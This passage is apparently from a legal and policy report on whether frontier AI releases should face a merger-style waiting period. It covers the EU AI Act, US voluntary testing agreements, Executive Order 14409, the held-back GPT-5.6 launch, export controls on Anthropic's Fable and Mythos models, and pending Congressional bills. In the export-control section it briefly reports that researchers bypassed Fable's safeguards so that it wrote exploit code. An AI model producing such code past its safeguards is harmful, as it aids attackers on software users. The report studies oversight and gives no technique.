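A developer could first attack the amendment's legal basis. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. A developer might argue that a standstill is meant to prevent disasters and has little to do with trade between member states. The Commission argued in 2021 that some countries were already considering their own AI rules, and that differing national rules would split the market. The same argument applies to a standstill, because several national waiting periods would be worse for trade than one European one.

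The Merger Regulation is less helpful here because it rests mainly on another treaty article, now Article 352, which requires every government in the Council to agree. If a standstill for AI had to rest on that article, France, Germany or Italy could veto it.

The 2014 Tobacco Products Directive, which rests partly on Article 114, is a closer precedent. It requires manufacturers to notify national authorities six months before they put a new e-cigarette on the market. In 2016 the Court of Justice upheld the directive's e-cigarette rules in Pillbox 38, rejecting arguments that they were disproportionate and violated the freedom to conduct a business.

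A developer would probably raise both arguments again. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, but legislators may limit that freedom for a good public reason if they go no further than necessary. The Commission conceded in 2021 that its AI rules restricted this freedom and defended them as the minimum needed to prevent serious harm. Legislators defended the 2026 ban on sexual images as "closely tailored".

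A standstill would be harder to describe that way, because it would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The developer could add that the Commission can already block a particular model by emergency order, which is less restrictive. The Commission could reply that it can't issue the order in time if it receives the evidence on the day of release. Its case would be stronger if the wait were short, applied to few models, and ended early for those that raised no concerns.

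## Do voluntary testing agreements already work as a waiting period?

Europe would have to amend the AI Act to create a standstill for AI models, but in the United States something similar has already happened without an act of Congress. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, and the public got access 13 days after the first outside customers did. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. The request grew out of two years of voluntary testing and an executive order that Trump had signed that month.

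### What the testing agreements cover

The US government first arranged to test unreleased models in August 2024, when NIST's AI Safety Institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk.

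On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow the government to test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards block for ordinary users.

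Requiring access "prior to" release doesn't set a minimum testing period. A developer that gave CAISI a model on Monday and released it on Tuesday would satisfy that wording. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier company. The May agreements brought the number of companies to five, but Meta still wasn't among them.

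Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models on a voluntary basis. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6, lists evaluations of the model's hacking abilities by both CAISI and the British institute. Neither body can order a company to wait for its results.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order that would have given officials more time. The draft, which Politico published on May 22, had a 90-day review window, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Reports disagree about whether the review was compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* refers to "mandatory testing", but Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* describes a voluntary review of up to 90 days and says people in the industry wanted about two weeks. Fortune (2026)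 also describes the draft as voluntary, which seems more likely.

Trump canceled the signing on May 21. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". On June 2 he signed a version with 30 days.

The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations and to set the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination. In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly to help protect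 critical infrastructure.

The government has access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports describe this differently. AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), for example, says developers share their models "before public release", as does CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

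The difference affects who sees the model first. Suppose a developer gives officials a covered model on September 1 and lets them use the full 30 days. It can give the model to its trusted partners on October 1 and release it to the public the next day or the following March, because the order sets no interval between those two steps. If the 30 days ran before public release instead, a developer planning a public launch on November 1 could let its partners use the model throughout September and show it to officials only on October 2.

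The order's actual wording brings the government in earlier than news reports suggest, but it doesn't give officials any set amount of time before the public launch. It also doesn't specify what the 30 days should count back from if a developer has no partner stage and releases straight to the public.

The order's framework would provide for up to 30 days of access before the partner release, so even one day would be consistent with it. Under merger law, by contrast, companies must normally wait at least 30 days.

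The trigger is also unusual because it depends on what a model can do rather than on training compute. It could therefore cover a dangerous model that the state laws would miss because it was trained on fewer than 10^26 operations. But only cyber abilities count, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at helping people make biological weapons would not be covered.

Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas merging companies can usually work out for themselves whether they are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and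 that NIST publish criteria for partners, but accepts that an extra assessor would take more time.

#### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Agencies therefore can't use the order to justify a licence or a compulsory waiting period.

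Section 3(c) is narrower than a ban on compulsory licensing or preclearance, although a White House official later cited the order as barring both. It only limits what agencies can read into section 3 and leaves their powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models that same month.

Trump didn't give up much by including it. Like Biden, he needed a statute to bind companies, and the law and policy site Just Security pointed out that his order relied on none. The site argued that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt to impose permits.

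### How GPT-5.6 came to wait

GPT-5.6 arrived after Trump had signed the order but before agencies had designed the framework. OpenAI had three versions ready, and Sol was the most capable. By late June, the company had been previewing the model to officials for about a month.

Then two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the request was made because the model's capabilities were similar to those of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking skills. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part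 of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials supported a wider launch soon unless further tests raised concerns.

It's not entirely clear how much control the government had over the list of companies. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which amounts to a licence for each customer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's public announcement, describes a milder arrangement in which the government received notice, saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government".

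CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7 the company announced that all three versions would launch publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this as approval from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

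If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on June 26, the request delayed that release by 13 days, less than half of a merger waiting period. But officials had already been familiar with the model for about a month by June 26, so they had roughly six weeks with it in total.

Those 13 days also fell at a stage that the order doesn't regulate. The order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, and GPT-5.6's partners already had it. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, but here two White House offices made the request and CAISI did the testing. Officials were improvising, and OpenAI more or less acknowledged this when it called the arrangement a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process.

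### Did the tests change anything besides the date?

The tests clearly affected when the public got GPT-5.6. Whether they affected what it got is harder to tell.

One clue is the difference between the system cards, or safety reports, that OpenAI published for the limited preview and for the public launch. The launch card, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, adds a headline point that the company was taking a "more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The preview card's headline points didn't include this, though they did mention that testing would continue during the preview.

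So OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards in those 13 days, or it may already have had them in place and only measured or advertised them later. Even if it tightened them, the July summary doesn't attribute the change to CAISI. OpenAI and outside testers were also running tests at the time, and those tests or feedback from the first 20 companies could have prompted the change.

OpenAI conceded that the stricter safeguards could get in the way of harmless users. An authority might want safeguards like these to come out of a waiting period, and it would be useful to know whether officials had asked for them. A law could require CAISI to publish a short account of what it found and what the developer changed.

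In a separate case, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns, and reports present the decision as the company's own. Altman said the next day that "pacing our progress" sometimes included not training a model. Developers can evidently hold a model back without an official asking them to, but only if they find the problem themselves and are willing to accept the delay.

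### An unpublished framework and a "morally binding" accord

A repeatable process should have followed in August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House still hadn't released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

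It had not done so by mid-October either. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several things outsiders didn't know about the framework, including which models it covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, the British institute could lose its early access to American models, so a US process meant to increase testing could reduce it.

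The order makes no exception for open-weight models. If the framework exempts them, it leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo.

On September 29, Trump and several AI executives signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press named the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including adopting "robust internal controls", hiring an independent auditor to check them, and having a board committee review the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against unintended access to computer systems,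 an obvious response to the summer's break-ins.

None of these steps gives the government any time with a model before its release. Audits of a company's controls may well make its releases safer, but like the yearly audits in Illinois, they can come long after a launch. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

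According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Even if Congress did so word for word, the law would require audits but not a waiting period. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

### How the reviews compare with an objection window

Merger law shows what a company gets in return for waiting. The table compares merger law with the order and with the only release whose review is public in any detail.

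| | Merger law | Executive Order 14409, as written | GPT-5.6 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The companies must file and wait | None | None; the White House asked |
| Clock | 30 days from a complete notice, longer after a second request | Up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model | 13 days from limited to public release, with no fixed end date |
| Grounds for objecting | The deal may substantially lessen competition | None listed | Security concerns, with no published test |
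| If officials stay silent | The deal may close | The developer may release | In law, the same; in fact OpenAI launched after officials had finished more tests |
| Reasons | The agency has to argue its case to a judge | None required | None required |
| Court review | A judge decides whether to block the deal | The order creates no enforceable rights | No formal order to challenge |

The row on silence matters most to a developer. A company that has filed for a merger can set a closing date because it knows when the government's time runs out. OpenAI had no such deadline to plan around. Altman told staff he wanted a public release a "couple of weeks later", which turned out to be about right, but he couldn't hold officials to that date.

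Issuers of securities nearly always wait for the SEC's approval, but they can fall back on the statute, under which a registration takes effect automatically after 20 days. A developer that waits for informal approval from the White House has no such default, so for it the system works more like a licence than an objection window.

Voluntary agreements also lack court review, because courts generally review an agency's final decisions, and a request that a company accepts is hard to describe as one. The White House itself says it decided nothing. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 for three months at the government's request, it would have had trouble finding a decision to appeal.

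An informal review does have advantages. Officials can adjust it to a new kind of danger in days, as they did in June, and can let a few customers that defend networks start work while the rest wait. A statutory window with a single release date might not allow that.

### Licensing in disguise, or cooperation?

Several critics think the voluntary label is misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the limited preview that the order had set up an involuntary preapproval system, citing the restriction of GPT-5.6 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the August framework "voluntary" in name only. Their agreement is more notable because the two groups approach AI policy from quite different political positions.

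The Anthropic case is better evidence about the pressure on OpenAI than about the order, because the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control law. When OpenAI was deciding in late June whether to accept a voluntary request, it had just watched Anthropic lose two products to a mandatory Commerce order. The Information described staggered releases as a "new normal" after the government's confrontation with Anthropic.

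Nearly all the written evidence, however, supports treating the limits as voluntary. The order calls the framework voluntary and disclaims licensing, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its own limits as something it had agreed to, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI also had reasons to cooperate. It described the limited preview as the "strongest path to broader availability", and it was helping to design the process that would apply to its next models. Companies also often accept a short delay to avoid a worse rule later.

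Both accounts fit what happened. The GPT-5.6 case shows that a request was enough to delay one company's model for about two weeks, but a single case doesn't show that every developer would agree or that officials could get a much longer delay. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and a company with no government contracts and little to lose by displeasing officials would be the most likely to decline.

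The informality also disadvantages developers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the order's attempt to avoid licensing but warned in CyberScoop that it shouldn't become a way to punish companies for "political or other arbitrary reasons". A statute with listed grounds would make that harder. Under the current arrangement, an official could quickly clear one company's model and keep asking questions about a rival's, and the rival would have no rule to cite.

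The best test would be for a developer to decline a request and release its model anyway. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says Anthropic could in theory have ignored an earlier White House request about Mythos, because officials had no specific authority to block the model and were relying on the company wanting to avoid a worse relationship. Since Commerce's action in June, a developer that refuses also has to consider whether the government will use a law that doesn't require the developer's consent.

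## Can the US government hold back a model under powers it already has?

Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 against Anthropic. The act lets the department restrict what US companies send abroad and to whom. In June 2026 the department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use two models that were already on sale. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

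### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The US and British governments had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cited a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

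Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around those safeguards. The researchers' prompts led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

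Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12. It required a licence for any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

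The requirement did not cover US citizens or permanent residents, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

On June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the original restrictions.

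Lutnick announced on June 30 that the controls "are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. In return it had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes Lutnick's final paragraph, in which he reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

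Fable came back with a new classifier, an automated filter on requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. So this hold led to a known change in the product, which is harder to show for the delay to GPT-5.6. The value of that change depends on whose account of the flaw is right. According to Anthropic, the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work.

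Officials had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards before release, yet they later acted on a bypass that someone else had found. A waiting period of the same length might therefore not have prevented the dispute.

### How a private letter can require a licence

BIS, Commerce's export-control agency, runs the Export Administration Regulations under the 2018 Act. An exporter can usually check published rules, including a list of controlled items, to find out whether it needs a licence. BIS can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment.

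Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, naming particular customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says such letters often precede public restrictions, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

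Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

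The letter could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil, the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa opens a file of controlled model weights at Anthropic's San Francisco offices, Anthropic has exported the weights to Canada under the rule.

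### Is answering a prompt an export?

An ordinary user never sees such a file. Anthropic's servers run the model and send back an answer to the user's question. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce could be controlling.

| What Commerce might control | Whom the control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
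| Particular answers | Foreign users who get information needed to develop or use a controlled item | The letter did not identify any such answers or items |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated remote access to software as a service |

The model's weights fit the regulations best, but controlling their export would not have required Anthropic to cut off its foreign customers. The letter required this only if giving customers access to the model counts as an export.

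BIS had taken the opposite position on cloud software for years. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under them, a company is not exporting software if it lets a foreigner use it remotely without handing over the technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when the law firm wrote on June 30. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

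The rule on object code supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export definition excludes object code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Someone using Fable doesn't even receive object code, because the program never leaves Anthropic's servers.

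Congress also seems to have thought there was a gap. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The bill was still pending when the controls ended. A pending bill is fairly weak evidence of what an older law means, and weaker than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

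#### The government's best reply

Commerce could answer that access to an AI model reveals more about the underlying technology than access to ordinary software does. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, Commerce could argue that selling those answers counts as releasing it.

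But the same is true to some extent of object code, which the regulations exclude. Distillation also takes a large number of prompts, so the argument supports limiting bulk use much better than it supports cutting off a foreign lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

The military-intelligence argument has stronger factual support. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the claimed risk some basis in the public record. A China-linked group also reportedly gained access to Mythos, though the report came from a single source and Anthropic said officials had never raised it (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

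Even so, section 744.22 applies to particular countries, and the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce's best justification may be Anthropic's admission that it couldn't check nationality. A company that can't tell a Canadian customer from a Russian one can't enforce a narrower rule. That would at least explain a temporary worldwide control, though a company could also screen its customers before the control was lifted.

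The government would also have to deal with the regulations' exemption for widely disseminated software. If giving someone access to Fable counts as releasing the model, Anthropic could argue that it had already released Fable to the public on June 9 and that the exemption applied. Commerce would then have to explain why access counts as a release under one rule but not the other.

Commerce therefore had a plausible case for controlling the weights and a weak one for controlling access. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. The two analyses that discuss the letter's text, from Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown, are more skeptical.

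#### Did Commerce follow the right procedure?

On June 18, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what it would take to lift the controls, who would decide, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities.

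Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He explained that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-offs from other departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right about the letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce could use the emerging-technology power without following the process attached to it.

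Kessler also said that CAISI, another part of Commerce, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the dispute and found both sets extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what finding justified the controls, and Commerce has not published one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) has items from that summer on gun silencers and a $36 million penalty against Bosch, but none on the letters to Anthropic.

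### The lawsuit

The one known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a US company that had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the court to cancel the directive and stop the government from enforcing it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes Legion's argument that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects.

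A court might have had to decide whether answering a prompt is an export. It might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic or political importance.

Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

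The next developer to get such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on and very little time to seek one. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

### Would another existing power work better?

**Sanctions** would fit remote access better than export controls do. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat restrict transactions with foreigners, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment bars the government from using the Act to restrict informational materials, which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it would need another way to single out one company's model.

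**Rules on foreign communications technology** are a worse fit. Executive Order 13873 declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in US information and communications systems. It was designed for imports, so it would apply more naturally to a Chinese model entering the United States than to an American one going out.

Using **the public control list** would at least let developers see what is controlled. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a new control in a temporary category, with technical parameters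 that show developers the point at which the government becomes concerned. This would treat companies more equally, but it would still be a licence requirement and would not resolve the dispute about remote access.

The rule that removed the entry for weights also restricts remote access to advanced chips without calling that access an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS could attach this condition to the chips because they are plainly exports. It can't easily do the same to a model running on chips that never leave the United States.

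The Defense Production Act is not an adequate basis for holding back a model either. Its reporting power lets the government collect information, and its stronger powers suit scarce goods better than finished models.

### A power to stop one model

Export controls worked quickly. Anthropic lost its two newest products on the evening it got the letter, whereas the US merger agencies need a court order to stop a deal after the waiting period. Officials would want that speed if they believed a model was about to help someone attack a power grid. They could also send such a letter before a launch if they knew about the model, but no US law requires a developer to tell them about a planned release. They would probably depend on a voluntary preview under Executive Order 14409 or on a tip.

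That makes the threat of a letter useful even when the government doesn't send one. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could restrict who gets a developer's models if the developer bypassed the order's process, and that the industry now understood this. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael also argued that export controls could restrain AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

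The power has odd limits, though. Officials were worried about dangerous hacking abilities, but an export control doesn't stop an American criminal from using them. The US public lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by citizenship or residency. A developer that verified those details could receive the same letter and keep selling to Americans. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, the exemption for widely disseminated software would probably apply, so the power is weakest against open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

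Developers also can't tell in advance which models Commerce might restrict. Hoefer distinguishes two standards Commerce might be using. It could restrict only models that give adversaries something they can't already get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first standard. Under the second, it would hardly matter that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and nearly every frontier model might need a licence. CAISI can test models against either standard, but the government hasn't published which test results would lead to which restrictions.

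Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wants that power to come with a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) similarly criticized the lack of a standard evaluation process and of remedies short of a shutdown.

An objection window would apply to every developer whose model met the trigger, and each would know when its wait ended. Anthropic had to negotiate with Commerce, which had no deadline to respond. If Lutnick had stopped replying after June 12, the licence requirement would have stayed in force.

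## Which US proposals would have made developers wait, and what happened to them?

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills on frontier models, but few of the bills would have made a developer wait. The clearest exception is a July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, which set a fixed wait but gave officials no power to object. A 2024 Senate bill gave officials the power to stop a release but didn't clearly require the developer to wait for their decision. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

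### Warner's 21 days

The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The NSA would test the model, and operators of critical infrastructure could try it against their own systems in a secure test-bed. The NSA would then share security guidance, but the company could ignore it and release the model after the 21 days, whatever the NSA had found.

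The developer in the earlier example finishes its last safety tests on September 10, 2027 and plans to release its model 21 days later, on October 1. If it gave the NSA access on the day the tests ended, Warner's bill would not delay the release. But the developer could no longer move the launch up to September 13 to beat a rival, which the existing laws allow. The merger agencies can end their waiting period early for a harmless deal, but the bill does not let the NSA do the same for a harmless model.

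The bill covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It has no compute threshold. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out how to test for such abilities. But the duty to give access applies even if the board hasn't finished, so at first developers would have to judge for themselves whether they were covered.

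The enforcement section sets fines starting at $100,000 a day, but the Attorney General must first notify the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company could therefore release early, wait for the notice, comply within the seven days and pay nothing.

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists the bill as S. 5061, with no progress beyond its introduction. At the end of September, Warner tried to get an AI safety bill through the Senate, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*, Alexandria Brief). Ted Cruz of Texas reportedly objected to a version that would have given an AI Safety Board access to models 45 days before release.

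### A power to prohibit, with a gap in it

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other US senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before deploying one, a developer would have had to run a government-designed evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, then notify a new office in the Commerce Department and send it the results.

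The head of that office could open a review but had to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the review found that the developer had not sufficiently mitigated those risks, the office could prohibit deployment. The office had to explain its decision, and the developer could ask for a new review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison.

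The bill had most of the parts of an objection window, including a notice, a deadline, listed grounds, reasons and an appeal, but it had no express standstill. It barred developers from deploying a model that the office had prohibited, but did not bar them from deploying one that the office was still reviewing. If the office accepted the example developer's notice on September 10, it would have until December 9 to finish its review, and the bill would not stop the developer from releasing the model on October 1.

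The bill let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the notice, so Commerce might have imposed a wait itself. A rule requiring notice 90 days before release would have created a wait three times as long as the one for mergers. Without such a rule, a prohibition could have come after the launch. The prohibition could probably still have shut down a service on the developer's own servers, since the bill's definition of "deploy" includes providing access, but it would have come too late for published weights.

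The sponsors introduced the bill on December 19, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed in committee. They probably did not expect it to pass. One of them called it a "starting point for discussion" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Maggie Hassan's office.

### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Energy Department would set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment, and developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before deploying them. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more.

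The bill would require a developer to cooperate with the program but not to get a good result. It doesn't set a number of days between handing over a model and releasing it, so the delay would depend on how the department ran the tests and how quickly it asked for material. If officials found something alarming, they could report it to Congress, but the bill would not give them the power to stop the release.

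The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 29, 2025. A year later, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents, its sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### The FRONTIER Act and emergency orders

The most detailed of the 2026 bills is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its ordinary rules would not delay a release. They closely follow the state laws, with the same 10^26 threshold and a transparency report due by the day of release. Large developers would also need a yearly audit and a disclosure statement on file.

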